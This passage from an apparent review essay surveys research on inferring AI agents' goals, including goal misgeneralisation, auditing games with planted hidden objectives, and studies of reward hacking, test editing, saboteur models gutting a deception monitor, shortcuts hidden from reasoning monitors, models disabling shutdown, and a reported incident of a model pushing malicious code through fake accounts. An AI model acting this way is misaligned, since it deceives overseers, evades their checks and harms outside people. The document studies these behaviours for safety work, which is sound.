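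Langosco and colleagues instead compare how well two kinds of hypothesis predict the agent's path: that it is pursuing one of many possible goals, or that it is a "device", which reacts to whatever is in front of it by a fixed rule. They tested this on paths they had scripted in a small grid. The probability that the agent was pursuing a goal was above 0.999 for a path that led efficiently to where the goal used to be, and 0.07 for a path that wandered at random until it happened on a memorised route. The calculation is impractical for much larger environments, and the researchers note that it is hard to choose a sensible prior over goals.

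These experiments show that the failure can happen, but not how often it does, because, as Shah and colleagues point out, people designed many of the examples to display it. The CoinRun agents were also small networks trained from scratch on a single game, whereas today's language models are trained on a large part of the internet before they are trained on a task.

### Language models under the same test

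In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) applied the CoinRun design to multiple-choice mathematics. They trained language models on 1,266 problems in which the correct answer was always option A, then tested them on 135 new problems with the options shuffled. For comparison, they trained the same models with shuffled options from the start.

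| Model | Training | Correct | Chose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | shuffled | 67% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | always A | 26% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | before training | 82% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | always A | 31% | 94% |

The larger Qwen models mostly kept solving the problems under the same training. Size alone doesn't explain this, since the Llama model was bigger than one of the Qwen models that did so.

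At least one of the models that switched to A could still do mathematics. Another language model judged that, on 66% of the problems, the Qwen model with 3 billion parameters chose a wrong option even though its written reasoning supported the correct answer. A cruder check, which looked only at the last number in the reasoning, gave 19%, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Always choosing A also requires no planning, and one could reasonably call it a habit instead of a goal.

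In one of the group's smaller tests, the researchers asked the 1.5-billion-parameter model to choose between a harmful act and honest work. After the biased training, it chose the harmful act in 84% of samples when that was option A, and never when it was option B. An observer who saw only the first version might have concluded that the model liked doing harm. The habit of choosing A was hard to remove. After further training on shuffled mathematics, two of the three copies of this model still chose A on about 84% of questions in other subjects.

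*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a lemma about training environments that don't distinguish between two goals and applies it to honesty. A system trained on an evaluator's judgements may learn to predict what the evaluator will accept instead of reporting what it knows, even if every judgement during training was correct.

Leading commercial models have been put through a similar experiment in programming. A programming task usually comes with a description of what the program should do and automatic tests of its output. If the tests are right, an agent that wants to meet the description and an agent that wants to pass the tests will write the same program. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests so that they conflicted with the description. For example, a function whose correct answer was 2 had to return 3. They told the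 models to give priority to the description, so any model that passed the changed tests had broken its instructions.

OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of tasks from real software projects in which one test had been altered to require a wrong answer. It passed only 2.9% of short programming puzzles altered in the same way. Some models passed by editing the tests, which the instructions forbade. Others wrote programs that detected the altered test and returned the wrong answer.

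GPT-5's behaviour fits better with a goal of finishing the job in some way that the instructions appear to allow than with a goal of passing the tests. On puzzles with contradictory tests, its rate of cheating fell from 92% with the loosest wording of the instructions to 1% with the strictest. The rate for o3, an earlier OpenAI model, fell from over 85% to 33%. The loosest wording asked for all tests to pass, so a model that cheated was partly doing as it was told, but the rates were just as high with a version that didn't ask for this. The strictest wording told the model to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. An agent that wanted above all to pass would have ignored that instruction.

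Letting the models hand a contradictory task to a human had a similar effect in the software projects. GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. The rate of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had also been about 50%, but it changed much less.

Researchers have also tested whether models keep an assigned goal. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), agents assigned to reduce emissions first spent a period making profits as a means to that goal. The longer this period lasted, the more their later behaviour departed from the assigned goal, much as the maze agent went on collecting keys. All the agents tested also drifted when their environment pushed them towards a competing goal, though an explicit instruction to ignore other objectives considerably reduced the drift.

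Newer models resist this pressure better. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), most of them kept to the goal of maximising a fictional hedge fund's profits. But when they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued in the same direction. An observer who saw only what happened after the handover would attribute to the new agent a goal that it would not have pursued if it had started from the beginning.

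A model's own statements are another possible source of evidence about its goals. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) found that the preferences a range of recent models expressed didn't work as incentives in their behaviour. The study excluded the latest frontier models because of cost, and it acknowledges that such preferences might affect behaviour in environments it didn't test.

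### Unable or not trying

A language model that does a task badly may lack the ability or may not be using it. The score described earlier, from *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* by Tom Everitt and colleagues, separates these explanations. Its formula is

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of four blocks. Towers of randomly chosen blocks average 15 cm. The researchers calculate from the model's skill at measuring blocks that its towers could average 16.8 cm, but they actually average 16.2 cm. Its score is its actual improvement over random choice divided by its possible improvement, which is 1.2/1.8, or about 0.67.

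The middle figure is the hardest to work out. The models can't see the blocks, so they have to ask for measurements, which are typically off by about 10%, but they can measure a block as often as they like and average the results. The researchers first asked each model only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of that size on every block and stacked the two that seemed tallest.

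In the spring of 2025, researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. All eight took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step towards building a tower. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them several times, and continued without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full ability. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building towers when told which ones to build, but did no better than the other models when it also had to work that out itself.

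The researchers checked whether the models did worse because the larger tasks involved longer texts, and found that text length didn't explain the difference. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level that its abilities allowed. The models also ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score measures a stable property of the models.

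The method assumes that a model knows how to combine the smaller tasks, and that it tries at least as hard on a small task as on a large one. The first assumption seems safe here because the models' reasoning nearly always contained the right overall plan. The second is harder to check. If a model also held back on the small tasks, the researchers would underestimate its ability and give it too high a score.

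A low score also has more than one explanation. Everitt's group points out that companies may have trained their models to keep answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times. A model that measures once may be pursuing that other goal efficiently. The CoinRun agent would score badly on "get the coin" for a similar reason. The score measures only how well a model pursues the goal in the prompt, not what other goals it might be pursuing.

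### The useless key

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Raghu Arghal and colleagues tested whether GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, could walk to a marked square on a grid. The model received the whole grid as text before each move, so it didn't need to explore or remember. The researchers ran it ten times on each of 300 grids, which ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from completely open to maze-like. It chose worse moves on larger grids and on grids with more walls, as one would expect if ability limited its performance.

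The researchers then mirrored each grid, rotated it by 90 degrees, flipped it along its diagonal, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes makes the task harder, and none made a statistically significant difference. This is evidence against the agent having a goal such as "go to the top right corner", which one of Langosco's maze agents had learned because the cheese it was trained to reach had always been there.

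The next test added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. Without the door, the key had no use, but the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs. Of its non-optimal moves, 75% went towards the key. The 75% figure warrants caution because only about 3% of the agent's moves were non-optimal, and on an open grid about half of all random moves would bring an agent closer to any given square.

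A third layout had two equally short routes, with a useless key on one of them. The agent picked up the key in 67% of runs. An agent with no interest in keys would have done so in about half at most. So the agent seldom made a detour for a key, but tended to take one when doing so added no steps. It reached the goal in 71% of runs, against 76% on the same grid without the key, a difference that could easily be chance with 100 pairs of runs. Arghal's group suspects that the model had learned from its training texts that keys are worth having in games.

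The agent's goal could still be to reach the marked square, to do whatever the prompt says, or to finish the game the way people usually finish games. The third would explain its behaviour with the keys, and it predicts that a useless coin or a treasure chest would also attract the agent. The first two predict the same behaviour in these grids, because the prompt always told the agent to go to the marked square. A different instruction, such as to stay away from that square, would distinguish them.

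The researchers studied how the model represented the grid by training probes, small programs that predict a particular fact from a network's internal activity. The probes classified each square as containing the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. The best probes were right about 70% of the time. On average, they located the agent and the goal to within two squares, even on the largest grids, but they were poor at finding walls.

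These decoded maps can be used to tell whether an error comes from a mistaken belief or a missing goal. About 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the map decoded from the model's activity. Arghal's group infers that many of the errors came from an inaccurate internal map of the grid. This is plausible, but a wrong move will sometimes match an inaccurate map by chance, and more of the model's moves overall were right on the real grid (about 87%) than on the decoded maps (82.5%).

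Other probes predicted the model's next moves from its internal activity. They got the next move right 42% of the time before the model reasoned in writing and 66% of the time afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. Before the reasoning, they got all of the next five moves right 7% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. So the model's activity contains some information about a plan, but not a complete plan.

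Whether the model uses this information is less certain. The researchers replaced parts of its internal activity with activity from a grid in which the agent or the goal was elsewhere. The model's choices changed only when they did this in all layers of the network at once. A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use to make its decision. Audits that use internal states have the same problem.

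### A score for any goal

All these tests start with a goal that someone has already proposed. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose a measure that also works without one. They start from Dennett's view that we may ascribe a goal to a system to the extent that doing so helps predict its behaviour, and they measure how much it helps.

A goal is scored using a Boltzmann-rational agent that pursues it with reliability β, where β is set to the value that best predicts the observed behaviour. The score is the average log probability that this agent gives to each observed choice, minus the same average for an agent that chooses at random.

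Take a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best-fitting agent does so too, and the score is

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = 0.19

If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the score is −ln 0.5 = 0.69, the highest possible for one choice between two options. A mouse that moves at random scores 0. Multiplying the value of the cheese by ten does not change the score, because a smaller β cancels the increase.

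β can also be negative, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it. MacDermott's group suggests attaching a minus sign in such cases. That works because the score is about a particular goal, but it doesn't remove the double negative from the earlier theorems.

When nobody has a particular goal in mind, a program can search for the goal with the highest score. The researchers tried this in a grid of 40 squares with a cliff along one side. As they enlarged the target area from one square to four, an optimal agent's score for the true goal fell, because the target became easier to reach and reaching it was weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. The best score the search found stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest target squares, so a goal that included only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the true goal did.

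The selected goal was therefore too narrow. The size principle can also cause this error. Anyone who relied on this goal would not expect the agent to walk to another square if somebody blocked the nearest ones.

The measure is also biased towards means over ends. MacDermott's group proves that if an agent's actions affect an outcome only through something earlier, the agent scores at least as high for the earlier thing as for the outcome. For example, if a farmer's work affects their income only through the crops, the farmer will score at least as high for growing crops as for earning money.

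The score also depends on what a goal is allowed to be about. If it can be about the agent's own actions, any agent that behaves consistently gets the maximum score, just as the greedy planner fits any policy. If the observer leaves out whatever the agent cares about, the score can be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore describe the score as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides. The score applies only to the situations in which the observer measured it. On the original CoinRun levels, "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" would have had similar scores.

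### How finely to describe a goal

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude from problems like these that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Their most important argument is that a goal can be described at many levels of detail. A mouse heading for a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It may or may not accept cream cheese, and it may want to eat the cheese now or to keep it from the other mice. One can always add a further condition to a goal, and they see no general way to tell whether an agent's goal includes that condition.

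Changing the environment answers some of these questions. An experimenter can offer the mouse cream cheese or feed it first. Similarly, Langosco's group made the wall permeable to separate "move right" from "get to the wall". But each test settles only one distinction, and there are always more to draw. For example, "move right" could still mean "move right until signalled to stop".

Their second argument is that the score depends on the model that the observer has chosen. MacDermott's measure describes a single agent in an environment that doesn't respond to it as another agent would. If two mice in the grid are competing for the cheese and the first walks away from it, that mouse may have a poor sense of smell or may be trying to mislead the second. To tell which, the observer has to model what each mouse thinks the other will do, and the calculation soon becomes unmanageable. If the observer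 uses a simpler model instead, a mouse that bluffs skilfully will appear not to want the cheese.

Some of their other examples are less damaging. In one, the grid contains no cheese, so every way of moving is equally good for getting it, and the measure can't distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that doesn't. The score is 0, which seems right for a measure of evidence, since the mouse's movements in that grid give no evidence of whether it wants cheese.

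Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system would help identify its goals. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a probe given the networks' weights couldn't identify which task each had learned. They argue that different networks can pursue the same goal in different ways. Their experiment is only weak evidence against work like Arghal's, which looked for specific facts in the activity of a single model and found some of them.

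### What good predictions justify

The best reply is Dennett's view that a goal attribution is justified by the predictions it yields. An observer can check those without having a uniquely correct description of the goal. Someone deciding whether to let the CoinRun agent collect coins needs to know that it will run past them, and "move right" is a good enough description for that purpose, even if a more precise one exists. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) goes further and argues that, if we take Dennett's criterion seriously, the usefulness of treating AI systems as agents is good evidence that they are agents.

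Several attributions of goals or beliefs to an agent may predict its behaviour equally well in all the situations that matter to us, and then there may be no fact about which is correct. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) gives the example of a person who arrives at work and says they left their keycard at home. They may not believe anything as definite as that it is on the bed, in a coat pocket, or on some flat surface.

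Rajcic and Søgaard accept much of this position. They do not object to goal attributions as practical tools, provided that users state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings. The remaining disagreement is mostly about the word "objective", and an engineer does not need to resolve it.

Engineers need to consider the limits of these predictions, because a goal that predicts an agent's behaviour well in one set of situations may fail in the next, as the bounds on behaviour in new environments suggest. On all 100,000 of the original CoinRun levels, "the agent wants the coin" predicted where the agent would go, and anyone who had thought of no other explanation would have had very good reason to believe it.

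## Audits of models with a planted goal

Langosco's group could test "get the coin" against "move right" because they had thought of both. Someone who investigates an unfamiliar system may never think of the right goal, and usually can't check the one they settle on. Auditing games make that check possible. One team trains a model to have a hidden objective, and other teams investigate the model and report what they think the objective is. The first team knows the answer, so it can score the others.

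### Fifty-two false beliefs

Many later audits build on a game that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second program that scores answers roughly as human judges would. Marks's group gave a language model 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, trained it to exploit them, and then trained it to hide this. For example, according to *Diff Mining* (2026), the model believed that reward models rate recipes more highly if they contain chocolate, however inappropriate, and that they penalise nullable types, a feature of the programming language Kotlin.

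An auditor who finds chocolate in a model's soup recipe might conclude that the model likes chocolate, is a bad cook, or wants a high score and believes that chocolate earns one. Only the last possibility could also explain odd Kotlin code. One goal and a list of false beliefs account for 52 quirks that would otherwise need separate explanations, but an auditor who has noticed only one or two has little reason to suspect a common cause. *Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that outsiders can't recognise the quirks from the model's outputs alone, because the beliefs are fictional. Asking the model doesn't help much either. In a baseline test, an openly available copy of it admitted to exploiting reward models 0% of the time.

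Even so, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. The game also introduced a useful technique in which an auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. This is possible because a language model can continue any text. A model that has learned to hide information in its replies may still reveal it when writing as the user.

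People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, AI agents replayed it many times. A single agent won 13% of the time, and often lost because it stuck to an early hypothesis. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. The researchers had also used this game to develop the agents, so the agents may win less often in a new case. Access to a search of the training data was key to winning, as was access to interpretability tools, which translate a network's internal activity into something people can read.

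Both count as background knowledge about how the model was made and how it works. But the training data in this game were unusually helpful because they included documents that described the false beliefs, so an auditor could find the answer by searching for the right topic.

*Diff Mining* uses a different kind of background knowledge, a copy of the model from before the extra training. It lists the words that the training made more likely. For the open copy of Marks's model, the list included words connected with at least a third of the 52 beliefs, such as "chocolate" and "Kotlin", and "AI" was near the top. An auditor can use the list to decide where to look, but still has to work out that chocolate is not itself the model's goal.

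### Which kinds of access help

Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, to compare auditing tools on more than one model. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. In some versions the researchers planted the behaviour with conversations that demonstrated it, and in others with documents that described it. They then trained each version not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

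The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run counted as a success if any of its ten guesses was right, which is a lenient rule.

| Tools besides ordinary chat | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Writing the start of the model's reply, having it write user messages, or having it continue plain text | 34.5–35.0% |
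| Starts of replies, with a second model generating many varied prompts | 51.6% |
| User messages, with a second model generating prompts | 53.2% |
| Plain text, with a second model generating prompts | 58.0% |
| Summaries of earlier test conversations | 30.9% |
| Altering internal activity to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

For a language model, the prompt is a large part of the environment, so the best tools in effect tested the model in many environments, as Amin and Singh did with their mazes. The same techniques didn't help when the auditor had to write the prompts itself. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation, the auditor never used it. The attempt to make models more honest hurt the audits, because the altered models often admitted to misconduct they didn't engage in and the auditor followed these false leads.

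One case combined a clue with a changed environment. Some models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The auditor rarely noticed this in ordinary chat. When it had these models write user messages, they invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor then compared how the models treated people from different companies. When the behaviour was less strongly concealed, the auditor identified it in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

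Tools that read internal activity helped less. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from conversations, with the same concealment, they made almost no difference. With the stronger concealment, they lowered the rate by three or four percentage points. The auditor often failed to use what the tools found. For example, when it examined a model that faked solutions to impossible programming tasks, a tool picked out activity related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles.

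How the researchers planted a behaviour mattered about as much as the auditor's tools. Averaged over all tools, the auditor succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest models (documents, weaker concealment) and 22.2% on the hardest (conversations, stronger concealment). On the hardest models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Most of these successes identified a behaviour, which is not always a goal. For example, one of the 14 behaviours is flattery, and another is steering conversations so that the user becomes emotionally attached. A model that steers conversations this way might also flatter users, and an auditor who reported "flattery" would have described its behaviour correctly but missed its goal of creating attachment.

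### Saboteurs among harmless models

Auditors who know that a model has a hidden behaviour will keep looking until they find something. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) mixed three saboteurs with two harmless models to test whether auditors would also wrongly flag a harmless one. The saboteurs were versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had learned to damage Anthropic's internal work, for example by deleting test files, but had not been trained to evade an audit.

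An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations with five models and wrote reports. One researcher then had two hours to judge which models were saboteurs, and he classified all five correctly. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for each of the two harmless models. The agent's own reports and average scores exposed only one of the saboteurs.

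The agent had usually marked the incriminating conversations from the other two correctly, but their scores had little effect on averages that also included many instances of erratic behaviour, which the harmless models showed too. Bayes' rule multiplies likelihoods instead of averaging scores, so a single conversation that a harmless model would almost never produce can outweigh thousands that either kind of model could have produced.

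In one conversation, for example, a saboteur had to repair a crashing program that monitored AI systems for signs of deception. The saboteur emptied the program's lists of warning signs and reported that the problem was fixed. On its own, this could be a clumsy repair caused by a fault in the planner rather than the goal. That explanation is less plausible when the same model does several such things.

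The result is encouraging, but five models are too few to measure the method's accuracy precisely. A method that catches only 37% of saboteurs would still catch all three about one time in twenty, and one that wrongly flags half of all harmless models would still clear both harmless models here a quarter of the time.

### Recovering a reward from a model's answers

Instead of proposing goals one by one, an auditor could try to compute a language model's reward function by IRL. The prompt is then the state and the whole answer is the action. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, compare a model before and after training with a reward model. Such training usually includes a penalty for departing from the earlier version. If it reaches its optimum, the two versions are related by

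π_after(answer | prompt) = π_before(answer | prompt) × exp(R(prompt, answer)/β) / Z(prompt)

R is the reward, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the earlier version gives a cautious answer and a blunt answer 20% of the time each, and training changes this to 40% and 10%. The probabilities change by factors of 2 and 0.5, whose natural logarithms are 0.69 and −0.69. With β at 1, the reward for the cautious answer must be about 1.39 higher than the reward for the blunt one.

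There are too many possible answers to assign each one a reward separately, so Beigi and colleagues train a network to score answers and use its scores as the inferred reward. For each prompt, they give the network one answer from the later version and four from the earlier one, and train it to score the later version's answer highest.

The researchers tested this on language models trained with five known reward models. The rank correlation between the inferred and true rewards was between 0.81 and 0.89, and the two rewards ranked a pair of answers the same way 84% to 88% of the time. They also retrained the earlier version with the inferred reward. Another language model, acting as judge, preferred the result to the original trained model 46% to 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference.

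*Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on the pairs of answers that an inferred reward ranks wrongly or almost equally. These pairs can rule out rewards that easier pairs allow. As a made-up example, suppose the reward adds v for a swear word and w for an insult. In an easy pair, the earlier version's answer contains both and the later version's contains neither. If the later answer is better, v + w must be negative, but v could still be positive. In a harder pair, the earlier answer contains only a swear word and the later one contains neither. If the later answer is again better, v must be negative too.

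The method trains one part of the inferred reward on all pairs and a second part only on the failures, for which it requires a wider gap between the two scores. Patel and colleagues tested it on small language models that had learned to avoid toxic language, using 20,000 pairs per model family and a toxicity classifier as the source of the true reward. The table shows results for a model with 410 million parameters. The first score measures how well the inferred reward sorts good answers from bad (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). The second measures how far the inferred reward is from the true reward after adjusting for scale and any added constant, so lower is better.

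| Method | Sorting | Distance from true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL | 0.89 | 0.69–0.71 |
| Failure-aware, with toxicity labels to find failures | 0.90–0.91 | 0.63–0.67 |
| Failure-aware, without labels | 0.90–0.92 | 0.82–0.85 |

Without labels, the method had the best sorting score but ended up furthest from the true reward, although the paper's text reports that its distance was the smallest. Patel and colleagues prove that the extra constraints shrink the set of rewards that fit, but not that the true reward stays in the set. The method treats every answer from the later version as better than the earlier version's answer, but a language model's answers vary at random. If the later version happened to swear in one pair and the earlier one didn't, that pair would require v to be positive, and a method that concentrates on failures would give it extra weight.

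An inferred reward can be useful for retraining a model even when it is wrong. Models retrained with the failure-aware reward produced toxic text about 6% of the time, compared with 9% for standard IRL and 4% for the true reward. This is an example of Skalse's distinction between imitating an agent and understanding it.

Some of the ambiguity from the theorems remains even with unlimited data. Beigi and colleagues prove that their method determines the reward only up to a constant for each prompt, a little like potential shaping. Adding 5 to the reward of every answer to a given prompt changes nothing, because Z cancels it. The unknown constants don't matter if the model answers only one prompt. But in a long conversation, the model's answers influence what the user writes next. A model whose goal was to have emotionally attached users would value some of those messages more than others,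 and that preference would be in the constants the method can't determine.

The inferred reward also explains only the change from one version to the next. Any preference the earlier version already had is part of π_before, so the inferred reward does not include it.

A more serious gap is that the tests compare the inferred reward with the training reward, but the model may have learned a different goal, as the CoinRun agent did.

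Beigi and colleagues also break the inferred reward into readable parts, such as a reward for padding or for stock refusals. They need roughly 100 to 500 known examples of reward model exploitation to decide which parts reflect it, so the auditor must already have some idea of what is wrong.

### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and an observer can use it to distinguish goals that lead to the same action. In one of Treutlein's tests, an employee without the necessary authority ordered a saboteur to release another AI model. The saboteur refused, as a loyal model would have, so the refusal alone would have counted in its favour. But in its reasoning, it mentioned "my actual hidden goal" of sabotaging Anthropic, and considered that if this was a test, refusing might earn it trust and more freedom later.

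The researchers had removed the sabotage instructions and the reasoning about them from the training examples, so the model wasn't repeating those. However, it had also read documents that described its sabotage and gave a motive for it. A model that acquired such a goal another way might not describe it so clearly.

Written reasoning is itself behaviour, and training can change it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts (ways to earn the reward without properly doing the task) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts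 that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

If the two measures count the same shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones rose from 11 to 46. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The run with the penalty was small and not part of any released model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger runs.

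The run shows that an observer needs to know about a model's training before trusting what it writes. Suppose the model takes a shortcut on 20% of tasks and never mentions one it hasn't taken. If its reasoning doesn't mention a shortcut, the chance that it took one is 2.7% at the start of the run and 8.3% at the end. To someone who monitored only the reasoning, the problem would have appeared to shrink.

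### Goals that nobody planted

An audit can fail to find a goal because there isn't one or because the auditor missed it. Auditing games measure how often auditors miss planted goals, but goals that arise unplanned may be easier or harder to find.

There are good reasons to think unplanned goals are harder to find than planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow extra training changes a small, readable part of a model's internal activity, whereas an unplanned goal might develop more diffusely. No document in the training data would describe such a goal, and auditors might have no earlier version of the model without it for comparison. On the other hand, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), whose auditors looked for hidden abilities instead of goals, warn in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that models trained directly to hide something may be harder to detect than models that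 come to do so by accident, partly because the directly trained models needn't write out any reasoning about it.

Even in an auditing game, the experimenters know for certain only what they trained the model to do. Treutlein's group trained their saboteurs to behave normally on work unrelated to Anthropic, but the models also damaged some of that work, so "sabotage Anthropic" did not quite describe what the models had learned. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that Llama may have had undesirable habits before they planted any. An auditor who found one of those habits would have lost the game even though the habit was real.

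Detection rates from auditing games can still help an auditor judge a real model, if the auditor knows which planted models it resembles. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal. If the audit would expose such a goal 51% of the time, as with the easiest of Sheshadri's models, finding nothing lowers the probability to about 5%. If the audit would expose it only 22% of the time, as with the hardest, finding nothing lowers the probability only to about 8%. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether future models will be more like the easy ones or the hard ones.

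## Investigations of real incidents

When an AI system does something alarming that nobody trained it to do, investigators can't check their answer against a goal that someone deliberately gave it. They usually start from the record of one episode, which several accounts of the system's goals and beliefs would explain. But they can run the same model many times in a copy of the situation, change one thing and see whether it acts differently.

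### Models that prevented a shutdown

In May 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave language models a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, the model received a warning that its computer would shut down when it asked for the next problem. Some models disabled the shutdown and carried on. OpenAI's o3 did this in 79 of 100 runs, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 9 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 3.

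The prompt in those runs didn't ask the models to accept a shutdown, so they might have taken it for a fault to work around. When Palisade added a request to allow it, Gemini and Claude complied every time. But o3 still interfered in 7 of 100 runs, as did two other OpenAI models, codex-mini in 12 and o4-mini in 1. These models can't have interfered simply because they didn't know that someone wanted the shutdown to go ahead. But o3's fall from 79 runs to 7 is evidence that it had no overriding desire to keep running, since a polite request would be unlikely to remove such a desire.

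Many people nevertheless read the remaining cases as self-preservation. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tested whether ambiguous instructions could explain them instead. The prompt told the models to work through all the problems and also to allow a shutdown that would stop them from doing so, without saying which mattered more. In its written reasoning, Gemini treated the problems as its main job and the shutdown as an obstacle. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda changed the prompt to say that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing, Gemini, o3 and o4-mini stopped interfering altogether.

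A model whose overriding goal was to stay in operation or to finish the problems should have ignored the new wording, so the rerun is evidence that the models had neither overriding goal. More probably, their goal was to follow their instructions, and they handled a conflict between those instructions badly. However, a mild preference for staying in operation that gives way to a clear order would predict the same results.

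Palisade answered that ambiguity could not be the whole explanation. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) covers more models, including GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, and more wordings of the instructions. Clearer and more emphatic instructions made a large difference, but in some conditions a model still interfered with shutdown in up to 97% of runs despite an explicit instruction not to.

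Models also resisted shutdown more when the prompt stressed self-preservation, for example by telling them that they would never run again. This change is useful because a model that cared only about the maths would leave the same number of problems unfinished either way. The increased resistance could still mean either that the models place some value on their own survival or that the wording evoked the many stories in which a machine refuses to be switched off.

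The models were also less likely to obey the instruction when it appeared in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions that are supposed to carry more weight than a user's. An observer would not expect this from either a desire to survive or a desire to finish the problems. It looks more like a quirk in how the models learned to read prompts, which is part of the planner, not the goal.

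### An attack on a real programmer

The shutdown tests took place in an artificial setting and affected nobody outside it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported a more serious episode in July 2026. It had been testing how well AI models can break into practice networks to retrieve a protected piece of data, called the flag. It had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the safeguards that normally block such work. UK AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that in 10 of 122 runs, models had acted against real people and organisations outside the exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

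In the worst run, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. It then found a software project on GitHub that it thought might be connected to the practice network, but that belonged to a programmer who had nothing to do with the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model submitted a malicious change to the project and used fake accounts to press for its approval. When a reviewer pointed out the problem, the model called it an "honest mistake", pretended to fix it and tried again. The project never accepted the change, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

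Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas" in its notes, as if they were characters in the exercise. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), AISI did not yet know in August how far the model had believed it was in a fictional scenario.

One possibility was that the model honestly believed the programmer was simulated, and would have corrected this mistake if it had known the facts. Another was that it could tell the programmer was real but cared more about the flag. A third was that pursuing the flag had biased its judgement, so it concluded the programmer was simulated because that allowed it to continue. These explanations involve different combinations of beliefs and goals, but all three would produce the same behaviour.

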